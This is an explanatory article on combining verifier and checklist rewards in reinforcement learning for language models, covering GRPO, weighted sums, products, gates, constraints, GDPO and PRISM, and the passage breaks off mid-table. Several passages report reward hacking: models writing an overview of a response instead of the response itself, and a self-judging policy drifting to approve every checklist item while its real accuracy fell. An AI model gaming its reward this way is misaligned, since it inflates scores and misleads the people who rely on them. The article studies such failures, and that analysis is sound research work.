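# Combining verifier and checklist rewards in reinforcement learning, and whether the two goals trade off

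## What are verifier and checklist rewards, and what does it mean for two goals to trade off?

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

Developers often want an output that a downstream program handles correctly or approves and that readers find good. The natural plan is to write a reward for each aim and train on both. In 2026, the developers of a system that splits sentences into claims for a fact-checker did this and reported that neither aim had to be sacrificed for the other. People use "trade-off" for at least three different situations, and how much such a report establishes depends on which one is meant.

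### Policy, verifier and judge

Suppose a hotel trains a language model to write short notes telling guests how to reach the hotel by bus from the station. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The same request can therefore produce different notes, some more often than others.

A verifier is a program or model that checks an output, or a single claim in it, and returns a verdict or a probability. The hotel's verifier could be a small program that extracts the line number and departure time from the note and compares them with the timetable. The developers compute the verifier reward from the result. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. These checks can be exact in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests.

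The hotel can't use a timetable to check whether a note is friendly, so it needs a judge, a language model prompted to score an output either as a whole or on one criterion. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses "learned verifier" for a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about an output, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the same thing a judge. Many papers also say "rubric" where others say "checklist".

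### How a checklist becomes a number

A checklist reward is a weighted average of yes-or-no judgments. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues use,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which makes prompts with long and short checklists comparable. Their checklists, which language models wrote separately for each medical or science question, had 7 to 20 items. An essential item weighed 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and a pitfall 0.9, with the pitfalls phrased so that avoiding the mistake counts as a yes.

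With those weights, the hotel's checklist might be: the note names the stop where the guest gets off (essential, 1.0), gives the fare (important, 0.7), sounds friendly (optional, 0.3), and avoids unrequested sightseeing advice (pitfall, 0.9). The weights total 2.9. A note that meets everything except the fare earns a reward of 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. A note that meets everything except the name of the stop still earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, even though it doesn't tell the guest where to get off.

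Dash and colleagues analyse this problem of partial credit. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for an answer that consists of three bullet points, mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of these demands scores 2/3, though by a strict standard it fails and should score zero. The argument for partial credit is that all-or-nothing rewards can give every output in a batch zero, with no sign of which came closest. Averaging also reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. If errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ items is at most $1/(4K)$. Dash and colleagues concede that one judge's errors may well be correlated, which would make the reduction smaller.

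Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifier reward is algebraically a checklist with a single item of weight 1. The two kinds of reward differ in what does the checking and how much of the output the check covers, but the distinction is not always clear. For example, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and where a program can decide the item exactly, the method averages the program's 0 or 100 with the judge's score.

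Other designs change or replace the sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes checklists that give faults negative weights, where an output that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their experiments. The explicit sum is easier to inspect, but they found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

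### From rewards to training: GRPO

A reward only scores outputs. To change the policy, developers need an algorithm that turns scores into adjustments, and a common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It starts by having the policy write several outputs for the same prompt; Gunjal and colleagues used 16. Each output $i$ in a group of $G$ receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, a number that says how strongly training should make that output more or less likely:

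$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (std), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four of the hotel's notes earn rewards of 0.95, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25.

| Note | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.60) | Divided by standard deviation (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
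| B | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in notes A and B and lowers it for those in C and D. A clipping rule removes the benefit of pushing any token's probability past a set limit in one round of updates, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Then the policy writes new notes and the cycle repeats.

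Every token in a note gets the same advantage. If note A has a correct departure time and a muddled last sentence, training reinforces both. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, the advantage only measures an output relative to the others from the same prompt. If all four notes had earned 0.95, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

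Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and it can give small reward differences as much weight as large ones. If the four rewards on a second prompt lie ten times closer together, at 0.635, 0.605, 0.595 and 0.565, the advantages after division are still 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, even though the differences may be noise in the judge's scores. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is largest when the answers split evenly and zero when they all agree, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. A right answer's advantage is therefore about 3.9 if it is the only one in a group of sixteen, and 1 if half the group is right. Without the division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5.

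*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division. The textbook counters that a rare success on a hard question may be just what the model should learn from, and that Dr. GRPO gives it less weight. Both points hold, because the division amplifies both rare successes and small chance differences.

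### Why both rewards are proxies

The hotel wants high output quality, meaning that a note serves its purpose well, as measured by people or by judges that took no part in training. Neither reward measures that. Each is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the hotel wants. The timetable program would pass a note that reads only "Line 4, 16:40". The checklist would give full marks to a note that names the stop, states the fare, greets the guest warmly and explains the route in an order nobody could follow.

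Designers accept proxies because they track the intended goal under ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated among human drivers. But training moves the system away from ordinary behaviour, and the correlation can then break down.

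Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the proxy correlate with true reward under some base policy and that optimising it leave true reward below what the base policy achieved. They prove that a penalty for straying from the base policy can guard against this, and that a proxy that correlates better with true reward needs a smaller penalty.

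Models can hack checklist rewards too. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the output address the request directly. Dash and colleagues saw a more drastic case when they used one model as both policy and judge. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. As judge, the model had drifted towards answering yes to every checklist question. A separate, fixed judge prevents this drift, because the policy can then raise its reward only by changing its outputs.

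### Three situations that people call a trade-off

Three invented policies each have a score out of 100 on two goals: how often their notes pass the timetable check and how good human readers find those notes.

| Policy | Passes the check | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 50 |
| X | 60 | 55 |
| Y | 75 | 40 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. X dominates the base, but neither X nor Y dominates the other. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto frontier as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. For a policy on the frontier, no goal can improve without a loss on another. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

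If X and Y both lie on the frontier, the hotel faces a true trade-off, and a better training method cannot remove it. Going from X to Y gains 15 points on the check and loses 15 on quality. This might happen because the program most reliably reads stiff notes with one fact per sentence, which guests dislike.

A training conflict can produce the same kind of numbers. Suppose another team trains the base on both rewards and ends at (58, 46), with the pass rate up by 8 and quality down by 4. The loss came from the method, because X was attainable and is better on both goals. GRPO is one known source of such losses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers simply add the rewards up, GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

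Reward hacking can hide a loss in quality when quality is measured by the checklist reward, and can look like a trade-off when readers judge quality. Suppose a policy has a pass rate of 60 and its checklist reward has risen to the equivalent of 70, but readers rate its quality at 45. By the training scores, both goals have improved. By the readers' scores, quality has fallen while the pass rate has risen. But the timetable check may not have caused that fall. The policy may have learned to satisfy the checklist in ways that readers dislike, in which case a better checklist might recover the lost quality without lowering the pass rate.

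The formal definition of reward hacking also covers trade-offs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. This proxy reward ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would rank them the other way round. The pass rate and the quality score are also hackable under this definition, because they rank X and Y in opposite order. The definition is symmetric, so it does not specify which reward is the true one. Such a disagreement is hacking only when one reward matters solely as a stand-in for the other, and it is a trade-off when people want both things for their own sake.

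### What would show that no trade-off exists

Improving on the base in both measures does not show that the goals do not conflict. Developers who trained X could truthfully report gains of 10 and 5 points over the base, but these gains show only that the base lay below the frontier. Choosing between X and Y still means giving up some of one goal for more of the other. Almost any useful training can beat a weak enough baseline on two measures at once.

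A better test compares the jointly trained policy with specialists, which are policies that start from the same point and have the same training budget but each pursue only one goal. Suppose Y is the best possible result on the check and X is the best possible on quality. A policy at (75, 55) would then show no trade-off, because it matches Y on the check and X on quality.

When no such policy turns up, the next step is to trace the curve between the goals, usually by maximising a weighted sum of the two scores and varying the weights. With equal weights, X and Y tie at 57.5. With 60% of the weight on the check, Y scores higher, 61 to 58, and with 40%, X scores higher, 57 to 54. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that varying the weights should be enough to explore the whole frontier in convex problems, roughly those without separate local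 optima, and tests whether it is also enough for neural networks, which offer no such guarantee. If a different training method moves the whole curve outward, part of the apparent trade-off came from a conflict in training. If several good methods all stop at about the same curve, a true trade-off is the more likely explanation, though no finite number of runs can rule out a better policy.

All of this assumes that the quality scores come from readers or judges that took no part in training. If one axis shows the training checklist score instead, the sweep traces the frontier between two proxies, and a policy could reach (75, 55) on that chart while readers noticed its notes getting worse.

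## By what rules are several rewards combined?

GRPO requires a single reward for each output. Developers with two rewards must therefore combine them before computing the advantage, or arrange training so that no output receives both. Each method determines how much the policy can give up on one goal for a gain on the other.

Suppose the hotel's model answers the same request with three kinds of note. The timetable program now scores the share of details it can match, from 0 to 1. Note A is a terse line of data that scores 1.0 with the verifier and 0.2 on the checklist. Note C is warm and thorough, but the program can match few of its details, so it scores 0.2 with the verifier and 1.0 on the checklist. Note B is passable and scores 0.55 on both. Some common rules would reward the notes as follows.

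| Rule | A (1.0, 0.2) | B (0.55, 0.55) | C (0.2, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gate: checklist score if the verifier score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 |

### Weighted sums

Writing $R_v$ for the verifier reward and $R_c$ for the checklist reward, the weighted sum is

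$$R = w\,R_v + (1-w)\,R_c$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. The price is the same everywhere. At $w = 0.7$, a loss of 0.1 on the verifier costs 0.07, and a gain of about 0.23 on the checklist pays for it, whether the note was nearly perfect or nearly useless.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to research a question and write a report, adds four rewards, with weights of 0.5 for the checklist, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for the use of search. A report with worthless citations therefore loses at most 0.2, which a rise of 0.4 in its checklist score would offset. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to such trade-offs when one of the goals is safety or legality, because extra helpfulness can make up for a violation.

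No choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum. Note A scores $0.2 + 0.8w$ and note C scores $1 - 0.8w$, so the better of the two always scores at least 0.6, while B scores 0.55 whatever the weights. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same point about language-model training in general, that where the frontier curves inward, only its endpoints maximise a weighted sum. If a GRPO group contains one note of each kind and the weights are equal, B scores below the group mean of 0.58, so training makes B less likely.

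This is a defect only if the hotel cares about more than average scores over thousands of notes. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages (0.6, 0.6), which beats B on both goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses such mixtures to show that, when random choice is acceptable, the policies a weighted sum can find are enough to build the whole frontier of averages.

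But a guest receives one note, either A or C, not their average. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Averaging before or after combining the scores makes no difference to a sum, but it does to other rules, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) also notes. Multiplying the mixture's averages gives 0.36, which beats B's 0.30. Multiplying each note's scores first and then averaging gives 0.20, which loses to B. GRPO scores each output separately, so a product used as its reward favours B.

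The sum is also an unreliable way to get the mixture. At equal weights, A and C tie, and the reward does not keep them in balance. At any other weights, one of them gets a higher total reward than the other.

Some methods change the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One of their methods multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when the latest checkpoint extends the frontier found so far. This method beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons, which covered three algorithms and three sets of weights. With GRPO and accuracy-focused weights, for example, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens.

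The factor seems unlikely to have caused that gain. It scales an increase in one reward and a decrease in another equally, so their relative weights stay the same, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. If the GRPO runs used that division, the gain probably came from chance. A method by Lu and colleagues does change the relative weights. It uses the gradients to estimate how much learning each goal still improves the model and shifts weight accordingly, because some goals stop improving early and would otherwise keep their full share of the updates. They report that it produced better frontiers than fixed weights in fewer steps.

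### A sum inside each checklist item

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), the method of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, combines the two kinds of check within each checklist item. A language model wrote weighted checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter judge marked each response 25 times on each item, and the researchers averaged the marks. If a program also checked the item, they averaged its verdict with the judge's mean mark. The response's score was the weighted average over all items.

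RLCF uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO takes pairs of responses with one marked as better and trains the model to favour that one. The combined score only decides which response is marked as better, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. To remove uninformative pairs, RLCF keeps only the 40% that differ most on at least one checklist item.

One of their examples shows why they wanted both checks. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, a model produced a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program gave it 100 and the checklist judge gave it 0. But averaging can also weaken a correct program check. If the program correctly finds that a required word is missing and gives 0, but the judge gives 90, the item still scores 45.

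The baselines used the same instructions. One imitated the larger model's answers. The others used DPO on pairs of answers ranked by a trained reward model (Skywork or ArmoRM), by a judge rating four general qualities, or by a judge giving a single score without a checklist. In the table, FollowBench and InFoBench measure whether answers meet the constraints in an instruction, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

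| Training | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 69.9 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved the model's results on every benchmark, including IFEval, but Skywork did better than RLCF on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Skywork also improved results on InFoBench, but lowered them on FollowBench and, on average, on IFEval. The NeurIPS version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds that RLCF improved two models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

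The ablations test the combination more directly, and they show that adding exact checks to a judge does not reliably improve results. The FollowBench score was 75.3 with both the judge and the programs, 73.8 without the programs, and 73.6 without the judge. On constraints about content, the combination scored 66.4, while neither check alone did better than the untrained model's 60.0. On constraints about format, where programs should help most, the combination scored 64.0 and the judge alone scored 68.7. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, removing the programs raised the FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3 and the Arena-Hard score from 19.4 to 23.1.

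### Products and gates

The product, in its weighted form, is

$$R = R_v^{\,w}\,R_c^{\,1-w}$$

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean, the square root of the plain product, and it ranks outputs in the same order as the plain product. Under both, how much a gain in one score can offset a loss in the other depends on the output's current scores. For note A, raising the checklist score from 0.2 to 0.3 offsets a fall in the verifier score from 1.0 to 0.67. Under an equal-weight sum, it would offset a fall only to 0.9. The same gain therefore raises the reward more when it is made on the lower score, and a score of zero on either goal makes the whole reward zero.

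Rewards that are multiplied together must never be negative. Suppose a wrong answer scores −3 for correctness, and format scores 1 if right and 0 if broken. The product is −3 for a wrong answer with the right format and 0 for one with a broken format, so training would favour breaking the format.

Nonlinear rules also made performance worse in experiments with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a log-product can in principle reach compromises like B, which a sum misses, but the nonlinear rules it tested broke the assumptions behind PPO's clipping. It applied those rules to the goals' separate training losses, so the problem may not extend to a product of rewards, which reaches the algorithm as an ordinary score.

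A gate withholds a reward unless the output meets a condition:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_c & \text{if } R_v \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the gate, the reward is zero if the verifier score is below the threshold $t$, whatever the checklist score. Once the verifier score is above $t$, raising it further does not increase the reward. At a threshold of 0.5, B gets a much higher reward than A. At 0.6, B gets zero and A gets the higher reward, 0.2, although the notes are the same. If the verifier only returns 0 or 1, the plain product and the gate are the same rule.

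*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines a gate with a sum. The reward is normally a weighted sum of a final-answer reward and a checklist reward, but a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both. Liu and colleagues also tested gates, which can stop a policy from earning an easy reward while neglecting a hard one. However, if every output in a group fails the gate's condition, the policy learns nothing from that group, as with all-or-nothing checklists.

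### Constraints with a penalty multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, developers can set a minimum. The hotel might ask for the best checklist score among policies whose average verifier score is at least $d$. In constrained reinforcement learning, the usual method introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and turns the problem into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_c] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_v] - d)$$

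where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over its outputs. Training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ fixed, the policy trains on $R_c + \lambda R_v$, an ordinary weighted sum. Then the algorithm compares the average verifier score with $d$ and raises $\lambda$ if the policy falls short or lowers it if there is room to spare, never below zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) brings this scheme to GRPO. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets it out for many goals at once, with fixed weights on the soft goals and multipliers on the hard ones.

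*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how the multiplier behaves in a DPO-based method with a limit on harmfulness. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was within it. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers picked a limit that balanced the two well. Somebody still has to decide how much of one goal to give up, but they do so by setting a threshold, which is often easier to explain than a weight.

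Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it even when most of its outputs fall below the minimum. Suppose the hotel requires an average verifier score of 0.5. The best policy writes A 37.5% of the time and C 62.5% of the time. This meets the minimum exactly and averages 0.7 on the checklist, well above B's 0.55. But most guests get note C, which scores only 0.2 with the verifier. The multiplier that produces this mixture is 1, which gives A and C combined scores of 1.2 and B a score of 1.1. The policy is therefore maximizing a weighted sum again, and a weighted sum never selects B.

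The remedy is to limit how often outputs fail. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents that must stay within a budget. Its multiplier rises when the share of runs that overspend is above a target and falls when the share is below it. If the hotel allows at most 10% of notes to score under 0.5 with the verifier, the best policy writes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. The multiplier settles at 0.45, which is what a note gains on the checklist by being C instead of B. Whenever the multiplier settles above zero without hitting a cap, the failure rate ends up exactly at the target, so the policy uses its whole allowance of failures.

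The same work leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division would change the gradient from which the method derives its updates.

### Training in stages

Developers can also train on one reward first and then the other. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *STAIF* for instructions that mix soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, with hard constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON. They built about 31,000 instructions, averaging 7.8 constraints each.

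Stage 1 trains on the soft constraints with a variant of DPO that compares each good response with three bad ones at once. The researchers produced the bad responses by giving a language model altered instructions that dropped half of the soft constraints, dropped all of them, or reversed their meaning. Stage 2 trains on the hard constraints with GRPO, and the reward is the share of these constraints that the response satisfies according to the programs.

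In stage 2, breaking soft constraints does not lower the reward. A policy that had learned to write note C would get a higher reward by moving towards A, even though the note would lose warmth. Only a small penalty for drifting from a reference model limits this loss. The outcome therefore depends on whether the policy retains what it learned about soft constraints in stage 1.

It does, according to the measurements that Hong and colleagues report. On CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B fully satisfied 46% of instructions after stage 1 and 51% after stage 2. A second base model, Tulu3-8B, went from 33% to 35%. General ability also held up. Qwen's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.4 to 7.5 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics went from 91.6% to 91.4%. But these general tests compare the finished model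 with the model before any training, so they can't show whether stage 2 reversed any gains from stage 1.

Another experiment, using Qwen2.5-7B, compared training in stages with training on all constraints together. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint. IFBench is a harder test with constraints unlike those in the training data.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
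|---|---|---|
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| Both methods, each on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Separating the constraints added about three points on each benchmark over using both methods on everything. IFBench is the better evidence because the researchers used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both benchmarks test only constraints that a program can check, so the comparison doesn't show whether separation helps or harms soft constraints. The results also come from single runs, so differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

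Program-checked and judged criteria can also be trained on together instead of in separate stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts both in one checklist and trains on them in a single GRPO loop.

### Separate policies mixed at generation

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that merging rewards into one training signal is itself the problem, because conflicting goals then compete within the same update and the resulting compromise serves each goal poorly.

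Their system, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for outputs that fail on any of them. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix determines which policy the model acts as. Training the negative policy changes only its own prefix, so examples of failure don't alter the shared model. To generate a token, each policy gives every candidate token a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and PRISM combines them:

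$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ is the logit from the positive policy for reward $k$, and $z^{-}$ is the logit from the negative policy. Developers can change the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ after training.

The mathematics behind PRISM doesn't support the strong form of the argument. Liang and colleagues show that the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus penalties for scoring low on any reward and for drifting from a reference policy, factors into the positive and negative policies. With ideal training, mixing the policies would therefore give the same distribution over whole responses as mixing the rewards. If the hotel combined only the two positive policies, with equal weights and a reference policy that gave all three notes equal probability, A and C would still rank above B, because 0.60 is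 more than 0.55.

The negative policy can reverse that order. If its penalty is 1 minus the lower of a note's two scores, the penalty is 0.8 for A and C and 0.45 for B. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and both positive weights at 0.6, A and C total 0.56 and B totals 0.57. B comes out ahead because the penalty combines the scores by a different rule, taking the lower of the two. In practice, PRISM trains its negative policy on a geometric mean of the rescaled advantages, which is a product rule.

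If PRISM does better than a sum, this added penalty may be part of the reason, and the rest must come from how training proceeds. Separate policies could prevent a training conflict but not remove a true trade-off. The experiments test PRISM on science questions with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The overall score averages three percentages across two benchmarks, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA: answers in the right format, correct answers, and answers that were both.

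| Base model | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.44 | 44.40 | 44.96 | 62.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.18 | 54.27 | 63.30 | 71.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.71 | 67.55 | 68.01 | 69.31 |

PRISM leads in every row, but its overall score of 71.34 seems to be an error. The GPQA percentages for that run are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which average 47.62, while the table gives 58.45. With the corrected average, the overall score is 65.93, and the lead over GDPO shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.6.

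Neither the product nor the sum is reliably better, even on one task with the same two rewards. The product beat the sum on the first model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, but lost by almost nine points on the second. Most of that loss came from format on GPQA, where the product reached 38% and the sum 77%. The product gives no reward for good format when the answer is wrong, but that probably doesn't explain the loss, because it should have hurt DeepSeek-R1-1.5B even more, since that model started with no correctly formatted answers.

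PRISM's large lead on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B also comes mostly from format. On GPQA, 81% of its answers had the right format, against 28% for the best baseline, while its accuracy was 33.0%, against 30.8%. On the largest model, every method lowered GPQA accuracy from the original 33.9%. PRISM lowered it the least, to 31.9%.

On BFCL-v3, a benchmark for calling software tools, the format was right in 64.4% of cases with the sum, 88.2% with the product, 93.8% with GDPO and 95.2% with PRISM. The benchmark's own accuracy measure, which ignores errors in the surrounding format, varied much less, at 51.3%, 51.0%, 52.1% and 53.5% respectively. For helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored highest on all three datasets, with an average of 3.41 on Alpaca against 3.26 for the best baseline. Those scores came from reward models made by the project that supplied the training rewards, so they don't show whether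 people would prefer the answers.

An ablation on the tool-calling task tests the argument more directly. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered format from 95.2% to 94.0% and accuracy from 53.5% to 52.6%. The shared version still beat the plain sum by 30 points on format, so most of PRISM's advantage over the sum didn't depend on giving each reward its own positive policy. Separation helped a little, but the tables give no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to tell whether a difference of about one point is noise.

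PRISM also needs more computation, because with three rewards it runs four branches for every token. Running the branches in parallel kept the time per response to 2.12 seconds, against 2.01 for a single policy, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of branches. The researchers report that PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 training steps, while other methods needed more than 6,000. With four branches per token, fewer steps may not mean less computation.

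Unlike the other rules, this one lets users choose the weights after training. On part of the tool-calling benchmark, raising the weight of any one reward improved the corresponding measure. In one example, a user asked to buy two cinema tickets. The model called the purchase tool with the right details when most of the weight was on correctness, but when most was on format, it wrote a tidy response that looked up the film's showing times instead of buying the tickets.

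## Can the arithmetic of training set compatible rewards against each other?

After a rule combines the rewards, GRPO rescales the result within each group of outputs. This can leave one goal with very little influence on training, even when a single note could do well on both. A different calculation can reduce this conflict, which comes from the training method but looks like a trade-off between the goals themselves.

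### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026, starting from a small example. Suppose the hotel samples only two notes per request and gives each note two yes-or-no rewards, one for passing the timetable check and one for sounding friendly. On one request, the first note earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another, the first note earns neither and the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

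GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases, so it reinforces a note that succeeds on both goals no more strongly than a note that succeeds on one. Totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. Totals of 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which again gives −1 and 1. (Liu and colleagues report −0.71 and 0.71 because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

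GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for output $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. The advantages are now −1 and 1 on the first request and −2 and 2 on the second. The weights must be applied after normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor applied before it.

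A last step normalises over the whole batch, meaning all outputs for all prompts in one round of training:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, the second request's advantages stay twice as large as the first's. When Liu and colleagues left the step out, training sometimes failed to converge.

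In effect, GDPO gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards agree. If the same note scores higher on both rewards, the normalised scores add up. If one note passes the check and only the other is friendly, the scores cancel and both advantages are zero, as in GRPO.

Separate normalisation can't produce a signal from two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards that are exactly opposed, even in a larger group, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO does better there. Their example has three outputs that each have a total of 1, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. They write that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages, but with equal weights their formula gives zero. The first reward normalises to 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, the second to −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, and the two sets cancel.

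### How the larger spread drowns out the smaller

Normalising the rewards separately matters more when one varies much more than the other. Suppose the verifier returns 0 or 1 and the checklist scores each of four notes 0.5 or 0.7.

| Note | Verifier | Checklist | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +1.18 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.78 | 0 |
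| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.18 | −2 |

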